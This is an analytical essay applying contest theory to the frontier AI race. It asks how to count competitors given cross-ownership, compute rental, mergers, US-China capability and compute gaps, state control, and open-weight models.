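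The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People facing a 90% maximum risk played unsafe as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's taste for risk did not predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did play unsafe more often.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a round in which the rival had played unsafe as after one in which both had played safe. When both had played safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind took more risks.

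That second effect is fragile. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimates instead associate a bigger lead with slightly more unsafe play. The simpler regressions, which look for one effect of position across all situations, find no clear effect. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people respond to unsafe play with unsafe play than that falling behind causes it.

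Either way, every race in the experiment had two contestants with the same options and the same prize, but players' choices varied with what had happened so far. The effective number cannot reflect this, since it stays the same when two contestants swap places. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in computing power during 2025, while the effective number went from 4.6 to 4.5. If trailing does make a developer less careful, the pressure to cut corners moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind.

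## Are firms that share owners or computing power separate contestants?

By the autumn of 2026, Google was renting computing power to three of the other four developers in Epoch AI's dataset (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) and renting some from the fourth, SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google also owned 13% of Anthropic. The counts so far treat these companies as five separate contestants, each spending its own money to beat the others. Whether that is right depends on how the ties between them change what a company gains by spending more.

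### Who owns part of whom

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is the largest. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) put it at about 27% in March 2026. By the end of June it had fallen to about 25%, according to Microsoft's annual report, because OpenAI had restructured and taken money from other investors. Microsoft accounts for OpenAI as a minority holding, not a subsidiary.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4% (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it can convert them only while it owns no more than 12%. None of these shares carries a vote. A company set up by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*,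 2026), and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic and reported a $3.2 billion gain on that holding in one quarter (Microsoft, 2026).

SpaceX's purchase of xAI is the only complete takeover among these links. It left the number of contestants unchanged, because SpaceX had no frontier models of its own.

### What a passive stake does

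A stake is passive if the owner shares in the profits but has no say in decisions, which describes Google's position at Anthropic. Suppose firm A owns a fraction α of its only rival, B, in a lottery contest for a prize V. If A spends x and B spends y, and A's chance of winning is p, A expects

Vp − x + α(V(1 − p) − y) = (1 − α)Vp − x + αV − αy.

A has no control over the last two terms, so it acts as if the prize were (1 − α)V. B's managers still compete for all of V. Solving the lottery with these two prizes gives total spending of

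(1 − α)V/(2 − α).

With no stake, total spending is V/2, or half the prize. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held about 14% of Anthropic, which lowers the total to 46.2% of the prize. The November figure of 13.4% gives 46.4%. Almost all of the reduction comes from Google. At the November stake, its spending falls from 25% of the prize to 21.5%, while Anthropic's falls only to 24.9%.

The same steps work for n equal contestants when one of them owns a fraction α of another. Total spending then equals that of n − α equal contestants, so a 13.4% stake lowers the count by 0.134. An effective number calculated from the winning chances alone misses most of this reduction. In the two-firm case it is 1.99, because the chances are still close to even, but the firms spend as much in total as 1.87 equal contestants would.

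| Stake | Two contestants, lottery | Two contestants, all-pay auction | Five contestants, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Google in Anthropic, 13.4% | 46% | 81% | 79% |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 14.6% | 46% | 79% | 79% |
| Amazon, all notes converted, 23.6% | 43% | 67% | 79% |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, 25% | 43% | 66% | 79% |

The percentages are total spending as a share of the prize, counting the owner as a contestant in each case. Stakes of this size barely change total spending in a lottery with five contestants. They change it much more in an all-pay auction between two firms, because the firm without a stake knows that its rival will never spend more than (1 − α)V. If a third equal developer with no stakes joins the auction, total spending again equals the whole prize and the part-owner does best to stay out.

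The formula also leaves out how the owner's money affects the firm that receives it. Google had put about $23 billion into Anthropic before the share sale and added $10 billion at the sale. If cheap capital lets Anthropic buy computing power for less, Anthropic buys more of it. In the two-firm lottery, if Anthropic paid about 15% less, the two firms together would buy as much computing power as they would if Google had no stake.

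Microsoft also receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed cap, according to om.co. If that share applied to the whole prize, OpenAI would keep 80% if it won and Microsoft would get the other 20%, so both would compete as if the prize were a fifth smaller. Combined with Microsoft's 25% stake, this would lower total spending in a two-firm lottery to 34% of the prize. But if OpenAI expects to reach the cap whatever happens, the payment is a fixed sum and doesn't affect how hard either company competes.

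### Full mergers

When one contestant buys another outright, the combined firm makes one spending decision instead of two. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002) studies this case. In a lottery with n equal contestants and a prize worth V, each contestant expects a profit of V/n², so two separate firms together expect 2V/n². If they merge and the merger doesn't lower their costs, the merged firm is one of n − 1 equal contestants and expects V/(n − 1)².

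With three contestants, a merger of two is profitable because it raises their combined profit from 2V/9 to V/4, where V is the value of the prize. With four or more, a merger of two is unprofitable. In the four-firm case, the merging firms' combined profit falls from V/8 to V/9. They cut their combined spending from 37.5% of the prize to 22%, and each rival responds by raising its own from 19% to 22%. The rivals gain most, with each one's profit rising from V/16 to V/9 without taking part in the merger.

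By this analysis, four or more equal developers would not merge voluntarily. That is a problem for Armstrong and colleagues, who recommend mergers as a way to make the race safer.

Modest savings reverse the result. If a merger of two among four firms lowers the cost of each unit of effort from 1 to c, the merged firm wins with probability (2 − c)/(2 + c), and its profit is the prize V times the square of that. This exceeds V/8, the two firms' combined profit before merging, once costs fall by about 4.5%. With five firms the required saving is 5.8%, the largest for any number of equal firms. A merger among four firms also becomes profitable if it avoids a duplicated fixed cost, such as a training run, worth 1.4% of the prize.

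Savings of this size seem plausible in AI. Two labs that train similar models each pay for many of the same experiments, and a merged lab could use both sets of chips for one larger training run. The benefit of combining their research staff is less certain, because researchers can leave after a merger and take what they know to a rival.

Merging two labs doesn't always remove a contestant. Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, but a count of firms had already treated them as one contestant because the same parent company funded both.

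### Renting computing power from a rival

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A surprising amount of it comes from competitors. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus described a deal in which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. By October the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and up to $120.5 billion in total, according to calculations based on both companies' filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*), and the start-up Reflection AI pays it $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

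In the lottery model, a company that supplies computing power to a rival may still be competing with it. Let X be the total computing power in the race, measured in chips, and V the value of winning. If SpaceX gives Anthropic a chip that it was using well itself, its chance of winning falls by 1/X and Anthropic's rises by 1/X. The chip is worth the same to both, so there is no gain from trading it. If the chip was idle, SpaceX's chance falls only by its share of the computing power divided by X, while Anthropic's rises by one minus its own share, divided by X. With the shares from the end of 2025, SpaceX loses 0.10V/X and Anthropic gains 0.81V/X, so any price between those amounts benefits both. A trailing developer therefore loses little by renting spare chips to a stronger one.

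SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, and the chips did not match, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

Rented chips count toward the company that uses them. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Moving that many from xAI to Anthropic in the 2025 figures lowers the effective number of contestants from 4.5 to about 4.2. The number of firms stays at five, and xAI's planned expansion of its second data centre could reverse the change.

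### Suppliers that train their own models

Microsoft and Amazon supply chips to OpenAI and Anthropic and also build their own models. Amazon sells the Nova family. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) announced MAI-1 preview, the first foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) it had trained entirely in-house. Epoch AI's company dataset covers firms for which developing models is "a core part of their business". That criterion is hard to apply to conglomerates. Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertising but is clearly a contestant.

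A simpler approach is to divide a company's chips by what they do. The chips Microsoft rents to OpenAI are part of OpenAI's effort, while the ones it uses to train its own models are part of Microsoft's and make it a contestant if those models come close enough to the frontier. The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers are harder to place, because OpenAI gets some of the revenue but does not operate the machines. Epoch AI leaves these chips out. It estimates that including them would add roughly 25% to OpenAI's computing power, and that including chips under similar arrangements would add about as much to Anthropic's. Adding both would lower the effective number by about 0.2.

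A supplier can also threaten to stop supplying. After fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", because computing power is scarce. That scarcity would also make the capacity hard for Anthropic to replace.

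Even so, being able to cut off a customer gives a supplier much less control than owning it would. SpaceX could take away some of Anthropic's chips, but it could not decide how Anthropic used the rest, and it would not receive Anthropic's profits. Anthropic also has other suppliers, and has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. In a statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud division its primary cloud provider and training partner.

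SpaceX would not gain much by cutting Anthropic off either. If that removed Anthropic from a race of five equal contestants, each survivor's expected profit would rise from 4% to 6.25% of the prize. On a prize of $1 trillion, that is a gain of $22.5 billion, against rent of about $37 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because rent is revenue rather than profit and SpaceX might find another tenant. But only SpaceX would lose the rent, while Google, OpenAI and Meta would each gain as much as it did. In a race of two, however, removing the only rival would be worth three quarters of the prize.

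### When to count two firms as one

A workable rule is to count two firms as one contestant if the same people decide how much both spend and the same owners keep the winnings. In practice, this means a parent company and a subsidiary it controls. All other firms count separately, with a deduction for any stake one contestant holds in another. Chips count towards the firm that uses them, and a supplier is a contestant only if its own models pass the test used to define the frontier.

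| Firms | Link | How to count them |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | Full ownership | One |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Full ownership | One |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4% stake without votes, chip rental | Two, less 0.13 |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Chip rental, 90 days' notice from 2027 | Two |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 25% stake, chip rental, revenue share | OpenAI only, or two less 0.25 if Microsoft's models pass |
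| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6% stake without votes, chip rental | Anthropic only, or two less 0.15 if Amazon's models pass |

Under this rule, the five American developers count as 4.87. Adding Microsoft and Amazon as equals would give a count of 6.47 instead of 7, and a lottery outlay share of 84.5% instead of 85.7%. This calculation leaves out Microsoft's holding in Anthropic.

The rule relies on formal control, but a company can influence a rival without it. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies that sell competing models, and those companies can see its pricing, according to its prospectus. Google can tie $30 billion of its promised funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Rivals can also depend on the companies they supply.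 One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI brought in about 11% of Microsoft's in the same quarter, according to Bishop (2026), *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Companies that need each other this much might compete less fiercely without being told to. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

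How much it matters whether linked firms count separately depends on how many other contestants there are. If Google and Anthropic secretly acted as one firm, there would be four contestants instead of five, and the lottery's outlay share would be 75% instead of 79%. Gan's scenario would not change, because four labs are enough to reach the ceiling. But if only three labs had a real chance and two of those acted together, Gan's labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%.

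## Should the count be of firms, of states or of blocs?

A government can tie AI companies together more tightly than shareholders or cloud suppliers can, because it can forbid a company to sell a product, export a chip or merge with a rival. If Washington and Beijing ran their labs as national teams, the race would have two contestants, and total spending in the lottery model would be 50% of the prize, compared with 80% for five equal firms. The count depends on whether the two governments have that much control. It also depends on the goal of the race, and writers disagree about what that is.

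### What the race is for

Most of the models so far assume that companies are racing for customers, and the scale of investment fits this view. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Chatham House, a research institute in London, puts the 2025 spending of the largest American cloud companies on data centres and other infrastructure at over $300 billion. These investors want a return, and they can lose their money to another American company as easily as to a Chinese one.

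American officials more often describe a race between two states for military and economic power. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples of this view in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, which argues against it. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance the goal. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to AI that China controls, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "speed wins". If the officials are right, the firms are only the means by which a state competes, and there are two contestants.

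The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races under way, one between about five companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen) and another between the two superpowers. He thinks the races are connected, and that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the need for what he calls mafia-like behaviour by the American companies.

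Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that states are racing at all. A race needs a finish line, and they see none in military AI, where each side keeps adding capabilities. They also argue that AI knowledge leaks, so a country that speeds up its own progress also speeds up its rival's. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model. In the commercial market, Arbel and Tokson find few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its customers.

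In a contest model, this argument concerns V, the value of the prize, more than n, the number of contestants. If the loser catches up within months, winning is worth little more than losing, so two states would have little reason to spend much, however intense their rivalry. A state that wrongly believes V is large will still spend heavily, and Arbel and Tokson warn that each side then takes the other's spending as evidence that the race is real.

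They discuss two objections to their own argument. The first is that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They reply that these leads rest on factories and unwritten know-how, whereas AI advances spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. The second is that a lead could compound if AI began to improve itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Their second reply is weaker, because a short lead is worth more when progress is faster, and progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index has sped up.

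Chatham House expects more contestants. Governments are spending more on defence and worry about depending on American or Chinese suppliers, so the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the UK and Ukraine are building their own industries for AI with both civilian and military uses. It calls its conclusions speculative and says the United States and China remain firmly in the lead in frontier AI.

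### How far are Chinese models behind American ones?

A state is hardly a contestant if its best developer has no chance of winning. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured the gap with a method from educational testing. The method treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted these two quantities to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. OpenAI's newest model at the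 time, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher, giving it more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months older. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 scored 90%. On an unpublished CAISI test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. I find CAISI's figure more convincing because it chose its tests before seeing any results, and developers cannot train on an unpublished test.

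However, CAISI is not impartial. In a letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites reports that the White House had forced out two CAISI directors and stopped the agency from publishing some assessments. Political control over what gets published could bias the public record even if every published test is sound.

Later Chinese models came closer. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February on cyber tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated its lag on two indexes.

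| Chinese model, 2026 | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, all tasks | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, cyber tasks | 4 |
| Kimi K3, July | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July | scaling01, Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 |

Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, according to scaling01, and Chinese labs do well on these. Harder tests still showed a clear gap. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

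Many news reports give the US-China gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9% for May and 6% for June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. Stanford's index had already put it at 2.7% in April, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing. Percentage gaps also shrink when tests get easy, because two good models both score near 100%. By late October, a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) in a South Korean newspaper.

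Each lag in the table is the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched, but a contest model requires the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. To estimate this forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores until it reached the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. The trend reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The 90% range is about nine to 14 months and covers only uncertainty about the trend.

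Whether China lags by five months or 11 is disputed, but the choice changes the count only slightly. If a head start helped the best American lab against the best Chinese one as much as in Gan's model, where a one-year lead gives odds of 2.5 to 1, China would win 41% of the time with a five-month lag and 30% with an 11-month lag. The effective number of contestants would be 1.9 with the shorter lag and 1.7 with the longer one.

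### Computing power

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Huawei, its main designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye (2026) calculated this partly from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

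If winning chances were proportional to the output of these two chip makers, China's chance would be 4% and the effective number of contestants would be 1.1. This understates China's position today, because its companies also use foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the computing power they rent abroad could nearly triple from this year's level by the end of 2027, to the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s.

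The forecast depends on American policy. In November 2026, Washington and the American labs moved to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the use of American models' outputs for training, according to a newsletter by Parekh (2026), *AI*. A headline in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. If the United States instead sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI chip deficit*.

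In the lottery, an export control raises one side's cost per ticket. If it doubled the Chinese bloc's cost in a race between two blocs, China's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 33%, and each side would spend 22% of the prize instead of 25%. The United States would therefore be more likely to win and would spend slightly less, although Nvidia would lose the Chinese sales.

### Third countries

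No third country has a developer close to the front. Ferguson considers the French company Mistral the only real European contender and notes that its best model ranked 114th on one leaderboard in the spring of 2026. The rank makes Mistral look further behind than it is, because a few companies hold many of the places above it, but its training runs in the compute inventory were also much smaller than the leaders'.

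Chatham House distinguishes the race to build the most capable models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. It expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. Their success would make the industry more multipolar without adding a contestant at the frontier, but it could draw customers away from the leaders and so make winning the frontier race less valuable.

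If a European developer entered with a 10% chance of winning, leaving the United States with 50% and China with 40%, the effective number of states would rise from about 2 to 2.4, and the outlay share from 49% to 58%.

### A race within a race

Ferguson's two races need a model with two levels. Economists have studied such contests since the 1990s. In *Group competition for rents* (1996), Katz and Tokatlidu modelled groups that compete for a prize, which the members of the winning group then compete for among themselves. Wärneryd used a similar structure in *Distributional conflict and jurisdictional organization* (1998) to compare a single national struggle over resources with one split between regions. Konrad's survey of the field, *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests* (2009), covers both as nested contests.

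If six equal firms, three in each of two blocs, all compete in one lottery for a prize, together they spend 5/6 of its value, or 83%. If each bloc instead acts as one contestant, with no competition inside it, the two blocs together spend 50%.

Now suppose that the blocs compete first, and the three firms in the winning bloc then compete for the prize. We can solve this backwards. Once a bloc has won, its firms are in an ordinary lottery with n = 3. Each spends 2V/9, for a total of 2V/3, or 67% of the prize, and expects a profit of V/9.

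In the earlier race between the blocs, winning is therefore worth only V/9 to each firm. Let the firms of one bloc spend A in total and those of the other B, so that the first bloc wins with probability A/(A + B). One more dollar from a firm in the first bloc raises this chance by B/(A + B)². The firm stops adding dollars where

(V/9)·B/(A + B)² = 1.

The blocs are alike, so A = B and A + B = V/18. Spending on the race between the blocs is therefore 5.6% of the prize, and spending on the race inside the winning bloc is 67%, for a total of 13/18, or 72%. In a single race, n equal firms spend 1 − 1/n of the prize, so this total is what 3.6 firms would spend.

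The blocs spend so little against each other because each firm pays for its own contribution but shares the benefit with the two other firms in its bloc. A government could correct this by setting its firms' contributions. Victory is worth V/3 to the three firms together, after their spending in the inner race, so if both governments did this, the two blocs would spend V/6 in total, or 17% of the prize. Adding the 67% from the inner race gives 83%, the same as for six separate firms.

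If the inner race comes first, the three firms in each bloc compete to become its champion, and the two champions then compete for the prize, V. Each champion spends V/4 and expects a profit of V/4. The firms in each inner race compete for that expected profit and together spend two thirds of it, or V/6. The two inner races together cost V/3 and the final costs V/2, so total spending is again 83% of the prize. A champion keeps everything it wins, so no firm holds back for the benefit of others.

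This match with six separate firms holds only in the simple lottery. Gradstein and Konrad showed in *Orchestrating Rent Seeking Contests* (1999) that spending is higher in a multi-stage contest than in a single-stage one when effort has diminishing returns, and lower when returns are increasing. With a Tullock power of 0.5, spending is 50% of the prize in the two-stage race and 42% in the six-firm race. With a power of 1.2, the figures are 92% and 100%.

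The three firms in the winning bloc might also split the prize equally instead of competing for it. Winning is then worth V/3 to each, and the steps above give total spending of only V/6 if nobody directs the firms. Both a shared prize and central direction are needed for total spending to return to 50% of the prize, as with two contestants.

| Two blocs of three firms | Total spending | Same as this many equal firms |
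|---|---|---|
| All six race at once, each for itself | 83% | 6 |
| Domestic races first, then the two champions | 83% | 6 |
| Blocs first, then the winning bloc's firms; nobody directs the firms | 72% | 3.6 |
| Blocs first, then the winning bloc's firms; governments set contributions to the bloc | 83% | 6 |
| Winning bloc shares the prize; nobody directs the firms | 17% | 1.2 |
| Winning bloc shares the prize; governments set contributions | 50% | 2 |

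Katz and Tokatlidu found that blocs of unequal size spend less than equal ones. With two firms in one bloc and four in the other, spending in the third row falls from 72% to 60% of the prize. The smaller bloc wins 80% of the time, because each of its firms expects a larger share of the prize and so contributes more.

Most AI spending counts both in the race within a bloc and in the race between blocs. A chip that improves an OpenAI model helps OpenAI against Google and the United States against China. In the lottery, a firm's chance of beating its compatriots is x/A and its bloc's chance of winning is A/(A + B), where x is the firm's spending, A is its bloc's and B is the rival bloc's. The product is x/(A + B), the same chance the firm would have in an ordinary race among six firms. The 72% applies only to spending that helps the bloc without helping the firm against its compatriots, such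 as sharing security research with domestic rivals. American and Chinese labs probably spend little on such work compared with training models, so for most of their spending the right count is the number of firms, unless governments direct the spending.

### Do governments control their firms?

The American government's control is greatest over chips. It decides which ones Nvidia may sell to China, even though Nvidia would like to sell more. Its controls on models have not gone as far. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

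The US government has also kept its role in model releases voluntary. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June, according to Ferguson, asks some companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. Companies can decline, as they can with the White House accord of September, although Basu notes that the accord's text mentions possible future laws.

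Ferguson explains this as a deliberate choice by the government not to regulate AI. A contest model should treat the firms as independent for as long as the government leaves its powers unused. Those powers still affect behaviour to some extent. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in the summer of 2026 because they were unsure of the legal position.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Chatham House cites the episode as a warning to companies about getting close to the military. The dispute also suggests that the government could punish a leading lab but could not instruct it as a parent company instructs a subsidiary,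 which weighs against counting them as one contestant. It set the state against one of its own strongest contestants, which a bloc with a single goal would have avoided. According to Khanna's letter, many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic for the removal of one CAISI director, a former employee of the company, after four days in the job.

China's government intervenes more directly. In March 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. That September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said that it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. These interventions restrict what firms can do, but none shows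 the government deciding how much a lab should spend on training or what it should train.

The Chinese government may also want a different prize. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and want to use AI across the economy instead. Chinese labs may have their own aims. If the two states did compete for AGI and China valued it half as much as the United States did, they would together spend 33% of its value to the United States, instead of 50%, and China would win a third of the time.

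### When to count a state and its firms as one

The rule for firms with common owners gives four criteria for counting a state's firms as one contestant. The firms should pool their results, so that an advance at one lab helps the others. They should also pool their computing power and share the prize, and the state should be able to stop any firm that no longer cooperates.

| Criterion | United States | China |
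|---|---|---|
| Pooled results | No; labs keep their methods secret from one another | Partly; many labs publish their models, but foreign rivals can use them too |
| Pooled computing power | No; labs rent chips from one another at a price | No sign of a common pool |
| Shared prize | No; each company keeps its own profits | No; companies compete for the same customers |
| Power to stop a member | Strong for chip exports, weak for training and release | Strong for staff, chip purchases and company sales |

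Neither country passes the test for counting as a single contestant. China comes closer to having the power to stop a member firm, but that power alone does not reduce the count. In the two-bloc example, total spending stayed at 83% when governments directed their firms without making them share the prize. A state would also have to take over the prize or divide it among its firms, for example by nationalising its labs or guaranteeing each of them a share of the profits. More of the prize may be shared in military AI, because a stronger army benefits the whole country, so a model of that race alone could reasonably use two contestants.

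For spending and speed, then, the count should be of firms in both countries, weighted by strength. Rivalry between the states can still change how the firms behave. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, it would raise enmity towards foreign firms. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the same derivation works when enmity varies between rivals, using each team's average enmity.

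Suppose that three American and three Chinese firms race, that the capability range μ is 1, and that each firm has an enmity of 0.2 towards compatriots and 1 towards foreigners. Each firm has two compatriots and three foreign rivals, so its average enmity is 0.68, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If better relations between the countries lowered enmity towards foreigners to 0.2, the chance would fall to 17%, with the same six firms. This supports Ferguson's claim that a détente would change how companies behave, but the result depends on firms not minding much if a compatriot wins. If enmity between compatriots were 0.8, the same détente would lower the chance only from 82% to 62%.

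The number of states matters most for agreements. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both governments have expressed concern about the technology's risks. In Gan's model, if each government set the pace for its own labs without agreeing with the other, the race would be roughly like one between two labs, which is much less intense than one between four or more independent labs. An agreement between the two governments could slow the race further. Both results require governments to control how fast their labs train models, and neither has yet shown that it can.

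## Does an open-weight follower count?

Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, so anyone, including their rivals, can use them for free. A free model can change the number of contestants (n), the value of the prize and the cost of each contestant's effort. Adding one to n for every open-weight developer accounts only for the first of these changes, which is often the wrong one to count.

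### How far behind are they?

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 at three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). Its researchers plotted the best open and best closed scores on the Capabilities Index over time, then measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. They treated a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught GPT-4 after 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. At times there was no gap, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

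Epoch AI found a lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. That is a generous standard, and the lag was six months when they required the open model to score higher outright. Epoch AI describes the gap as slightly larger than before, but its method had changed and the interval for its earlier estimate includes four months, so this is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

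A forum post, *How far behind are open models?* (2026), gives longer lags. It sets thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. For 2026, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not supposed to be available to developers.

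The way the lag is timed explains part of the difference from Epoch AI's figures. Suppose one closed model scores 50% in January and another scores 60% in June, and in October a new open model raises the best open score from 45% to 60%. The open model now matches a closed one that is four months old. But open models took nine months to match the first closed score and four to match the second, so the average lag is 6.5 months. The analysts chose this method because it makes the latest figure comparable with earlier ones. It measures how long gaps last, which is longer than the age of the closed model that the best open one can match.

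The lag is timed the same way on public and private benchmarks, so the difference between them needs another explanation. The analysts suspect that open-weight developers train on material close to the public tests, and Epoch AI gives a similar reason for thinking its own lag estimate is too short. Private tests can also overstate the lag. People who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. The private estimate of eight to ten months is therefore probably a bit high, and the public estimate of four to six months a bit low.

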